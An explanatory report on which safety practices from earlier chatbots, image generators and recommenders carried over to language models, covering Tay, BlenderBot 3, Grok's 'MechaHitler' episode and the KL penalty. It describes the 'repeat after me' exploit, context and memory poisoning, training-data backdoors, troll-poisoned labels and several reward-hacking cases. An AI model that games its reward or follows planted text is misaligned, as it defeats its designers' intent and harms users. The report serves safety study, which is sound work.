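# Which safety lessons from earlier chatbots, image generators and recommender systems carried over to language models

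## The earlier systems, and how to tell whether a lesson carried over

A large language model is a transformer network, a design published in 2017. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then usually tune it to act as an assistant. ChatGPT made such models a mass product at the end of 2022. By then, companies and hobbyists had been running other kinds of AI in public for years, and some of it had gone badly. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in March 2016 for producing offensive language. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) recounts how, at the end of 2017, a Reddit user named "deepfakes" was posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in.

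Episodes like these produced safety practices such as word blocklists, classifiers for abusive text and staged release. Only some of these reached the builders of language models. To identify which ones did, we need to know what the older systems did, because a practice that suited one design may depend on something another design lacks. We also need a fixed standard of evidence for saying that a lesson carried over.

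### The older systems

The first chatbots followed scripts that turned the user's sentence into a reply by rearranging it, or gave a stock remark if nothing in it matched. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described the best-known example, a program at MIT whose main scripts imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA scans the input for keywords, some of which outrank others, and applies a rule that belongs to the keyword it selects. If the input is "It seems that you hate me", the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, splits the sentence into four parts. A second rule then puts the third part, "hate", into the phrase "What makes you think I … you". The keywords and rules form the script, which is data separate from the program, so people could write new scripts, and did so in Welsh and German. Anyone who reads a script can see every template in it, but can't know in advance which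 words users will put into those templates.

Retrieval chatbots replaced the templates with a store of things people had already said, and answered each message with a reply from that store. The system in *Two are Better than One* (2016) drew on tens of millions of pairs of human utterances. It fetched up to 1,000 pairs whose first half shared the most words with the user's message, then scored each pair for relevance. *Deep Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems* (Boussaha, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) names Microsoft's XiaoIce and Alibaba's AliMe as products of this type, and points out that the list of candidates limits the replies. *Production Ready Chatbots* (2017) reports the view that systems in service at scale were more likely to use retrieval because users expected a human and had little tolerance for errors.

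A Markov-chain generator produces new text from a source text, choosing each word from those that followed the preceding word or words in the source. On Twitter this was mostly a hobby. Hack Education (2013) described a bot that collected other people's tweets under the hashtag #edchat, ran them through a Markov chain and tweeted the result. Freeman, in *Create markov chain ("_ebooks") accounts on Twitter*, told users of the code that decent results took several thousand lines of text, which is little enough for a bot's owner to read.

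Recurrent networks also write one step at a time, but they do not look up matches. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) trained an LSTM, the best-known recurrent design, to assign a probability to whatever comes next in a text. To generate text, the program samples from those probabilities, feeds the sample back in as if it were real, and repeats. Graves observed that such networks blend their training examples and rarely produce the same thing twice. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) used the method to build a chatbot that takes in the conversation so far and writes a new reply. They trained one version on 30 million tokens of helpdesk chats and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The subtitle version could answer questions that were not in its training data, which no retrieval system could do except by luck. It also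 answered that it was a lawyer when asked about its job, and that it was a doctor when the question was reworded. Because this design has no finite list of possible replies, the builder cannot check them all beforehand.

For images, the corresponding step was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. Random noise z goes into a generator G and an image G(z) comes out. A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is real. Training pits the two against each other over a single quantity, where x is a real image and E means the average:

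E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Each update to D raises this quantity and each update to G lowers it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if the generator matched the real data exactly, the best possible discriminator would output ½ every time, no better than guessing.

The original face-swapping tool was an autoencoder, not a GAN. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) describes it as having one shared encoder and two decoders. The encoder compresses pictures of either person into a common summary, and each decoder learns to rebuild one person's face from that summary. When a picture of person A goes through the encoder and then through B's decoder, the output shows B's face with A's expression. Users had to train the networks again for every pair of people. They did this with software on their own computers, so their requests did not pass through an operator.

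A recommender system creates no content. A pool of existing items and a record of the user's behaviour go in, and a ranked list comes out. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, describe the usual pipeline. Moderation filters remove forbidden items, a fast model cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 candidates, a slower model ranks those, and a last step rearranges the list for variety. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, had reported the same split between finding candidates and ranking them. The ranking score is, at its core, a weighted sum:

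score = w₁ · Pr(like) + w₂ · Pr(comment) + w₃ · Pr(share) + …

Each Pr is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this item. The platform chooses the weights, which can be negative, for instance for a click on "See Fewer Posts Like This". Thorburn and colleagues add that no real platform ranks by engagement (measured user activity such as clicks and viewing time) alone. Platforms also include terms that lower the rank of items that moderation has flagged.

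### Where a language model differs

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) divides a language model's life cycle into data preparation, pretraining, post-training, deployment and use. Safety work can happen at each of these stages, only some of which existed in the older systems.

The most familiar lesson is to clean the training data. Vinyals and Le removed common names, numbers and full web addresses from their helpdesk chats, and a hobbyist could filter a few thousand tweets by hand. Language models learn from a large share of the public web, so only software can do the filtering. Even for small systems, clean data didn't fully solve the problem. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that chatbots trained on clean data could still sound flirtatious or retaliate when users abused them.

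Pretraining, the long first round of next-token prediction, uses the same kind of objective as Graves's network. But a helpdesk network could do little besides helpdesk chat, while a pretrained language model has picked up skills that nobody specifically trained it for, including harmful ones.

Tuning, also known as post-training, comes next. The chatbot of Vinyals and Le had no such stage. Language-model companies adjust the trained model, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes its answers towards a higher score from a reward model trained on people's judgements. Much of an assistant's tendency to refuse or help comes from tuning. Many of its abilities do too, and increasingly so, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's international review of the field. The nearest counterpart among the older systems is the recommender's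 weighted sum, which also turns people's reactions into a number for software to maximise.

The system prompt is text that the company running the model places before the user's messages, with instructions on role, tone and limits. It resembles ELIZA's script in that both are data that someone can edit without changing the program. But ELIZA executes its script exactly, while a language model only takes the prompt into account when it predicts the next token, so an instruction makes a behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it.

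Deployment covers everything around the model once the public can use it, including filters on input and output, limits on access, and monitoring. A recommender's moderation filters are similar, but they act on items that already exist. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers now combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Deployment also includes any tools and memory attached to the model. These let it do things that a text-only model cannot, and there are few lessons about them to draw from the chatbots of 2016.

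Recommenders were ahead in using user feedback. They learn from a running record of what people click and watch. Language-model companies collect feedback too, but few use it to update a model within the day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on which suggestions users accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. It calls this approach unusual because most other providers use static datasets or paid labels. For its Composer model, Cursor reports that it takes about five hours to turn user interactions into updated weights, and that it tests each new version before release.

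### Four verdicts and their evidence

Each practice can end up under one of four headings, and a practice may fall under different headings at different companies.

| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Documents trace the practice from an older system to language models | A citation that adopts the practice, reused code or data, or a person who worked on it in both places |
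| Rediscovered | Language-model builders reached the practice with no documented link to the earlier one | Records of both versions, and no link between them in citations, code or staff |
| Set aside | Builders knew the practice and dropped it for a stated reason | Their own statement of the reason |
| Forgotten | A publicly known practice was missing, without a stated reason, when a comparable failure occurred | A public description older than the failure, a failure of the same kind, and proof that the practice was absent |

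A lesson has clearly carried over when later work reuses an earlier procedure. In 2019, Dinan and others asked crowd workers to write messages that would fool a safety classifier, then trained the classifier on the results. In a later paper, Dinan and colleagues write that Xu and others (2020) "extend the strategy" to live conversations, in which workers tried to draw unsafe replies out of a chatbot. Citing an incident is weaker evidence that a lesson carried over. Dinan and colleagues name one type of failure after Tay, which proves that they knew about Tay but doesn't show which precautions they drew from it.

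Whether a lesson counts as "set aside" depends on the reason given for dropping it. Dinan and colleagues report a 2021 result by Solaiman and Dennison that tuning a language model on a small, carefully chosen dataset can limit toxic output, as an alternative to filtering the pretraining data. A company that stopped filtering and cited this result would have set the filtering lesson aside. If it stopped without giving a reason, we couldn't judge what had happened to the lesson until a failure occurred.

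It is hardest to prove that a lesson was forgotten, because companies seldom publish lists of the safeguards they left out. A bad outcome isn't enough proof, since a filter can be present and fail. Cursor's training on live users, though it may resemble Tay's, doesn't count as forgetting a lesson, because Cursor tests each version before release and no comparable failure is on record.

### Hard cases

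A missing citation does not prove ignorance. Graves limited the size of certain gradients during training to prevent numerical trouble, and admitted in a footnote that the technique had been in all the earlier LSTM papers and the public code, "but I forgot to mention it anywhere". Only someone who read the code would have found it. Researchers can also take methods with them when they change jobs. Vinyals and Le built their chatbot on a framework whose lead author, Ilya Sutskever, left Google to help found OpenAI in 2015. Such a move shows that knowledge could have travelled, but it is evidence of inheritance only if the person worked on the practice in question at both places. Calling a lesson "rediscovered" therefore means only that no link has been found in the surviving documents, and an old code file could still reveal one.

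Two fields may also share a practice because both borrowed it from a third. Dinan and colleagues modelled their safety checks for chatbots on the unit tests and integration tests used in software engineering. A language-model company that runs similar checks may have taken the idea from them or directly from software engineering. Computer security is another likely shared source, especially for the practice of attacking one's own system. If the documents trace a practice back to one of these sources but never through a chatbot or a recommender, this report counts it as rediscovered with respect to those systems and names the source.

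Sometimes only the name of a lesson carries over. Weizenbaum remarked that people who typed to ELIZA credited it with knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves, and this habit became known as the "ELIZA effect". Dinan and colleagues use the term for something else, a chatbot agreeing with a user's hateful statement. Reminding users that the chatbot is a machine might help with the habit, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot from agreeing. Similarly, a company that calls its launch a staged release has adopted only the timetable if nobody checks anything between the stages.

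Even reused code shows only where a model's network came from, and doesn't show whether any safety practices came with it. The social network X states that the ranking model for its "For You" feed uses a transformer ported from Grok-1, a language model by xAI. PPC Land dates the publication of that code to 20 January 2026. This is the strongest kind of documented link between two systems, but it runs from a language model to a recommender, the reverse of the direction this report examines.

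### GPT-2 and BERT as the bridge

Two transformers, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, don't fit neatly into either period. They share the basic design of today's models but came before language models were consumer products. Researchers used BERT in 2019 to build classifiers for abusive text, and OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages that same year. Dinan and colleagues already listed both as large language models in 2021, but people were using them to do the older systems' jobs. For example, *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers* (2021) tested a generative model as a therapy chatbot when most therapy chatbots still retrieved their replies.

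This report treats early language models such as GPT-2, and the transformer chatbots of 2020, such as Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot, as intermediate between the older systems and later assistants. A practice that began in an older system and passed through an intermediate one counts as inherited if documents record both steps. For example, the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its original version during tuning, was used on recurrent networks, then on GPT-2, and later on assistants. A practice that first appeared in an intermediate system doesn't count as a lesson from an older one, even if it looks early from 2026.

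Xu and others ran one transformer classifier over both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and had the system return a canned response when a reply looked offensive. The classifier dates from the bridge years, but the practice of checking a chatbot's replies before they reach the user is older. Ram and others described doing this in 2017, with keyword matching and machine learning.

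## Learning from users while in service: Tay and its successors

A chatbot that learns from conversation takes in whatever people type and may later repeat it to someone else, whereas a recommender learns from clicks and viewing. Microsoft's Tay became the standard warning against this in 2016, but the evidence that learning put strangers' words into its tweets is weaker than most accounts suggest. If learning was not the cause, Tay does not support the usual lesson that a chatbot should not learn live from strangers.

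### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that wrote like an American teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company already ran a similar bot, XiaoIce, in China. On launch day Fortune (2016) reported that Tay had learned language from anonymised public data and would record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person. A day later, Fortune (2016) quoted Microsoft's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

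Users soon noticed that if they told Tay "repeat after me", it would post whatever came next. People then competed to make it say the most offensive things they could think of (Walker, 2016). Zeus News reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets and attributes many of the nastiest to copying. Other replies did not depend on the trick. When a user asked during an unremarkable conversation whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that the comedian had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied, "It was made up".

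Microsoft shut Tay down within 16 hours of launch. A spokesperson told eWeek that some users had coordinated to "abuse Tay's commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot (quoted in Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, 2020). He added that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not for this one, and that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

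Fortune had reported that Microsoft apparently had no automatic filter on specific terms, which doesn't necessarily contradict Lee. Tay gave safe, canned answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police, so some filtering existed, but it evidently did not cover text that a user dictated.

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March during a test. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second into the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it offline again and has never relaunched it. A successor, Zo, followed in December.

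### What is not known about how Tay learned

Two incompatible accounts exist of the "repeat after me" exploit. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that Tay was running ALICE, an old open-source library of scripted chatbot rules, and that Microsoft had failed to remove one of the rules. If so, the exploit had nothing to do with learning. Tay was repeating users' words by rule, as ELIZA would have, and a competent review of the rules would have caught the problem.

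The other account comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on computer systems. According to its case file, which PromptRiskDB reposts, Tay's conversations served as training data, and users used "repeat after me" to skew that data towards racist language. Rivas and colleagues go further and say the model retrained itself after every conversation. Their source is an earlier academic article, not Microsoft.

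Microsoft's statements fit either account. On the first day, the company said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", but did not explain how Tay learned. It has not said publicly whether the copying was a built-in feature or a learned behaviour. It is also not known whether users' tweets changed the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or were only added to a store of possible replies. The second is plausible if Tay worked like XiaoIce, which was a retrieval system.

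Tay's tweets don't show how much it learned from its users. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but the two tweets in their table are more than twelve hours apart and reply to different users. Even the Gervais reply might have come from the public data Tay had learned from before launch. Tay may well have absorbed something from its users that day, but nobody outside Microsoft can say how much of the damage that caused.

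### Four ways for users to change what a chatbot says

The uncertainty matters because each possible mechanism needs a different precaution. Users can change a chatbot's output by four routes:

| Route | What happens | How long it lasts | Do fixed weights close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoing | The program copies the user's words into its reply | One message | No |
| Current conversation | The model reads earlier messages and continues in the same vein | Until the conversation ends | No |
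| Stored memory and retrieved pages | The system saves a note, or finds a web page, and reads it before a later reply | Until someone deletes the text or stops the system reading it | No |
| Weight updates | Training on users' messages or ratings alters the model itself | Until someone retrains the model or restores an older version | Yes, until the next update |

A company that never trains on its users' data has therefore closed one of the four routes. The middle two are wider with language models than they were in 2016, because a model predicts each word from all the text in front of it, which may now include search results and notes from past conversations. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers both. An attacker can get a model to add an instruction or preference to its memory, or plant text in a thread that the model will read.

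According to MITRE's entry *Poison Training Data*, poisoned data can give a model a hidden weakness that stays inactive until a particular input triggers it, whereas Tay's failure was visible within hours.

### BlenderBot 3 and the second attempt

In August 2022, after Tay, Meta tried learning from the public. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of what hostile users can do to a system that learns from them. The chatbot was built on a 175-billion-parameter transformer, and any adult in the United States could talk to it on a public website. A footnote qualifies the word "continually" in the paper's title, explaining that training would happen in large batches and that "the model is not updated online".

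The public could not alter BlenderBot 3's weights during a conversation but could still influence its replies in other ways, with checks in place. The bot searched the internet and wrote short notes about the user, such as "I have a black cat", to reread later. Users could open a panel to see these notes. A safety classifier and a keyword list screened both the user's message and the bot's reply, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. It had canned messages for self-harm and for medical topics such as COVID-19. Users also had to agree not to deliberately provoke it into offensive statements.

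The bot still made false claims almost at once. Bloomberg's *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) reported that it was claiming Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Both Bloomberg and Meyer (2022), in Fortune, cited Tay as a precedent. Meta had not yet trained the model on any conversations from the demo, so the bot could not have learned these claims from them, although Bloomberg described chatbots as software that learns from interactions with the public. The claims more likely came from its pretraining data (which included a great deal of Reddit), from pages it had found by searching, or from users steering it toward them.

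Meta's publicity encouraged the confusion. In its launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta promised that the model would learn more and become safer as people interacted with it more, which is close to what Microsoft had promised for Tay. The post also presented Director, a method for learning from users' ratings, as part of the system, but Shuster and colleagues state that the released version did not yet use it.

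Meta left the demo running. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful" but defended public tests as necessary, and reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), paid workers later judged a sample of messages from the demo's first three months and found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, whereas users had flagged about 0.1% over the same period. Most people who see a bad reply evidently don't report it, so complaint counts are a poor measure of safety.

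#### Sorting helpers from trolls

To learn from the collected conversations, Meta first had to decide which users to trust. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for this called SafetyMix. The test trained a classifier on 200 messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe, with about ten messages from each user. The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were honest and 31% when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

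The best defence looked at each user's whole record. It divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and has that model predict the labels in the part left out. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, everything from that user goes. For the remaining users, only the disputed messages go. This cut the error rate to 12%, against 8% for an ideal filter that knew who the trolls were. A softer variant gives every message x a trust score:

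trust(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g(the same user's other messages)

Here f(x) is the probability the model assigns to the label the user chose, g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α sets the balance between the two. The filter drops messages that score below a threshold. Its error rate was 15%.

None of the methods helped against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe messages, word them to be hard to recognise, and mark them all as safe. The error rate was 21% with no defence and 28% with the method that had worked best elsewhere. This closely resembles Tay's situation, in which people supplied hateful text and nothing labelled it as hateful. Ju and colleagues point out that real chat logs have the same problem, since people don't label their own messages. On 527 messages from the BlenderBot 3 demo, taking the user's record into account identified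 bad messages better than judging each one alone. But this approach depends on trolls being repeat offenders, so it would help little against a crowd in which each person sends only a message or two.

#### What the public's data was good for

About 30% of participants in the demo had hostile conversations or sent toxic messages, according to Xu and colleagues, who sorted them with a classifier. Using a smaller version of the model, with 3 billion parameters, they compared several ways of learning from the logs. A separate reward model, trained mainly on human ratings, estimated what share of the bot's replies were good:

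| Training data added | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% |
| Everything the users had typed | 79.0% |
| Everything the bot had said | 84.2% |
| The bot's replies, with users' own thumbs up and down | 85.1% |
| The bot's replies, sorted into good and bad by the reward model | 90.4% |

Imitating the public, the method people usually attribute to Tay, made the chatbot worse, but learning from judgements of its replies made it better, especially once paid workers had supplied some of the judgements.

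Feedback training alone did not make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues then added examples that taught the model to decline unsafe topics. When these examples all used the same refusal, the bot became safe but overused the phrase, and only 39.7% of its replies scored as good. Varying the refusals and adding examples that discouraged refusing in harmless conversations brought safety to 99.6% with no loss of quality.

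The improved model, BlenderBot 3x, appeared in June 2023, ten months after the demo opened. Human raters judged 94.4% of its responses good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. Learning from public users worked, but only with a delay, a filter, paid raters and a test before release.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode lasted about 16 hours, as Tay's had, but xAI gave a different cause. It said that an update on the night of 7 July had brought obsolete instructions back into use, and that this was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the statement in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

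xAI says it found the harmful instructions by experiment, including by removing parts of the text to see what changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three passages it identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". As a result, xAI explained, Grok gave more weight to matching earlier posts in a thread than to refusing an unsavoury request, and it reinforced any hate speech that was already there.

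Other reports, including Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), traced the behaviour to a different line, added the weekend before, which said that Grok should "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on the Tuesday, but it isn't among the three in the later explanation. The two accounts differ on the wording, but both place the fault in the instructions.

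The only source for all of this is xAI. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, an outside expert said that Grok's pretraining data could have become more hateful as moderation on X declined, and that no one could be sure without seeing the data. But xAI's explanation accounts for the sudden change after one update, which a slow drift in the data would not.

Compared across the four routes, Grok's failure only partly resembles Tay's. xAI reported no rule that copied users' words and no training on the day's posts. Strangers' text reached Grok through the threads it read before replying, and xAI had instructed it to match their tone. Keeping the weights fixed did not prevent the failure. The two failures have little in common technically if Tay's worst tweets came from retraining, but if they came mostly from parroting, Grok's was a more elaborate form of the same failure.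 Both companies wanted a bot that would fit in with the people talking to it, on a network where some of those people were bound to be hateful. Microsoft's statement to Snopes (2016) described Tay as "designed for human engagement".

### Where the lesson stands

For weight updates, builders have kept a narrower form of the lesson. They still train models on input from strangers, but after a delay and with checks. Meta's version counts as inherited because Shuster and colleagues name Tay when they describe the danger, and Ju and colleagues, who cite Lee's apology, built filters against it. Cursor has cut the delay to hours, though a hostile user can do far less harm by accepting or rejecting code suggestions than by writing free text. No document links Cursor's pre-release tests to Tay, so its practice is at best rediscovered.

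xAI's statement during the Grok incident could be read as a return to live learning. It credited "the millions of users on X" with allowing the company to "quickly identify and update the model", in the words that Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes. More probably it meant that users complain and staff respond, since the repairs xAI described afterwards were to code and instructions.

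The old lesson has carried over least to memory and retrieval. Both are meant to let new text take effect immediately, which leaves no time to filter a batch or test a new version. How far the harm spreads depends on which users share the text. BlenderBot 3's notes came from one person's conversation and were visible to that person, while a web page can influence the answers that everybody gets.

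Grok 4 showed how this can happen within days of the first incident. When users asked the new model for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" posts that had since become a meme, and gave that name as its answer. Grok's earlier output had thus shaped its answer through search, without any training. xAI responded by adding lines to the system prompt telling Grok that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" about its own identity, and that it should avoid searching in such cases (Willison, 2025). xAI later added "even when asked" to the instruction against searching. This is a form of the Tay lesson, applied to what a model reads instead of what it is trained on, and xAI appears to have reached it independently. The instructions cover only questions about Grok itself, and like any system prompt instructions, they are not guaranteed to work.

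## Keeping a tuned generator close to the original: the KL penalty

Training a chatbot on judgements of its replies, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3x, avoids imitating strangers, but the judge is usually a program that only approximates what people want. A generator trained against it for long enough tends to produce text that scores well but is useless. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tuned GPT-2 to continue stories in a way that a classifier would rate as positive. With no other constraint, the model continued three different openings with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated its output 99.97% positive on average.

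A model tuned to maximize a reward can learn to score well without doing what its designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The standard guard against it is the KL penalty, which lowers a model's reward as its output probabilities move away from those it had before tuning. Researchers adapted the penalty for language models from earlier work on a program that wrote melodies.

### The objective and its optimum

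Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, started with an LSTM that had learned to predict the next note from the melodies of 30,000 songs. Its tunes were dull, and 63.3% of the notes belonged to some excessively repeated stretch. The team wanted to correct this with rules from a textbook on composition. But the rules were incomplete, and a network trained on them alone could forget what it had learned from real songs. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the network as a reference and trained another copy to maximise

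E[r(y)]/c − KL(q‖p)

Here y is a whole sequence, r(y) is its reward, p(y) is the probability that the frozen copy gives it, and q(y) is the probability under the copy in training. E is the average over what that second copy generates. The KL divergence, a measure that the team took from control theory, is

KL(q‖p) = E[log q(y) − log p(y)]

The KL penalty is zero when the two copies assign the same probabilities to every sequence, and it grows as the tuned copy gives high probability to sequences that are unlikely under the frozen one. A smaller constant c gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty.

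The best possible q has a simple form. Let Z be the sum of p(y)·exp(r(y)/c) over all sequences, and define

q*(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/c) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives log Z − KL(q‖q*). Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at q = q*. The ideal tuned model therefore multiplies each original probability by exp(r/c) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

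Suppose the original model has only two possible outputs, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and only the second earns a reward, of 1:

| | Output with reward 0 | Output with reward 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tuned, c = 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Tuned, c = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tuned, c = 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

With no penalty, the second output's probability would go to 1. The formula also shows why the penalty keeps out gibberish. If the original would write a meaningless string once in a billion attempts, and the string earns a reward of 1, then at c = 0.5 the tuned model still writes it less than once in a hundred million. At c = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, so the protection is much weaker. It is weakest for bad outputs that the original already often produced, because they incur almost no penalty.

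### Melodies and molecules

Jaques and colleagues tried three learning algorithms. The one they later applied to molecules cut the share of excessively repeated notes to 0.02%. It raised the share of notes in a motif from 5.9% to 73.8%, and the share of melodies that began on the home note of the key from 0.9% to 28.7%. Another network trained on the rules alone, without the frozen reference copy. That copy assigned the notes this network chose an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what notes picked at random from the 38 options would get.

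In 192 paired comparisons, listeners preferred the melodies of each of the three tuned networks to those of the original. The test didn't include the network trained on the rules alone, so it supports tuning with a reference copy but doesn't show what the copy contributed to the sound.

The second experiment, in which the network wrote molecules in a text notation, had weaker results. The reward covered chemical validity and several measures of usefulness as a drug. The model could exploit it by writing "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, "CCCCC…", so the team added penalties for both by hand. After tuning, the share of valid molecules rose only from 30.3% to 35.8%, and a general score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the model now tended to write simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Carbon was already very common in the original network's output, so the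 KL term barely penalized it.

### Chatbots that learned from recorded conversations

Two years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They tuned recurrent chatbots on 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply, collected from more than 40 earlier bots. They argued that a system should learn offline, from a fixed record, so that its builders can test it before release, "lest it learn inappropriate behaviors". For that warning they cite a 2016 Telegraph report on Tay.

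That citation supports offline learning and testing. The KL penalty had a more technical purpose, which was to keep the program close to replies the original model would be likely to give. A program that learns from a fixed record can't try out a reply to see how people react, so it tends to overrate replies it has little data on.

The reward combined signs that users were enjoying themselves with points for asking questions. Ninety paid raters then talked to the bots and scored them on five seven-point scales. The three versions with the KL penalty totalled between 13.98 and 14.67 out of 35, and the three without it between 10.58 and 11.91. One bot without the penalty asked a question in every turn and used all 30 of its available tokens, which led to phrases like "where did you say to me?". The lowest-scoring method drew candidate words from the original model and then picked the one its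 own estimates ranked highest. Restricting the candidates was evidently not enough if the final choice ignored how likely each one was under the original model.

The penalty prevented tuning from ruining the chatbot, but tuning with it improved the chatbot only in some respects. According to a footnote, the versions with the penalty drew warmer reactions from users than the untuned chatbot did, but no better ratings for quality.

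### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT, and a flipped sign

Ziegler and colleagues write that they follow both of these papers. Their version has the same optimum, with a constant β in place of c:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, ρ is the original GPT-2, π is the model in training and r is the reward. The reward was trained on human comparisons, which made this an early case of RLHF on a transformer. In some experiments, software adjusted β automatically by comparing the current divergence with a target, such as 10 for positive stories, and raising or lowering β by up to 2% at a time. With 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the tuned model's positive continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

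The team said the penalty keeps the output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward was trained, where its scores are meaningful. It also keeps the text coherent, which the raters' instructions for style did not ask for. When the team replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety, the model produced more varied gibberish with the same near-perfect score.

Ziegler and colleagues also report an accident that shows the limits of the method. A change to their code flipped the sign of the reward, so the model trained towards whatever people rated worst. They note that a reversed reward would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug had also reversed the KL penalty. The paper doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but since the penalty is part of the total reward, the two flips probably cancelled out and left the penalty working normally. The model therefore stayed fluent. Raters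 had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, and soon the model wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to halt a run, like the cord that stops a Toyota assembly line.

The penalty had worked as intended throughout, because it measures only how likely the original model was to write something. It keeps text fluent, including harmful text.

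Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They say their method follows Ziegler's, cite the 2019 dialogue paper among its influences, and add a KL penalty at each token against "overoptimization of the reward model". Jeff Wu and Paul Christiano, who worked on this paper, had also worked on Ziegler's. A later survey, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), also credits the 2019 dialogue paper with the idea of using a copy of the initial model. The KL penalty was clearly inherited, since every step from the LSTM to the assistant is documented.

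Tuning made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests despite the inherited KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary next-token training back in.

The penalty is still the usual choice for training on human preferences. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes it as widely adopted and significantly helpful against reward hacking, but argues that it leaves the model too little room to improve and looks for a better safeguard. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards solutions where the reward model is more accurate, and reports better results than with a KL penalty.

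### Reasoning models that train without it

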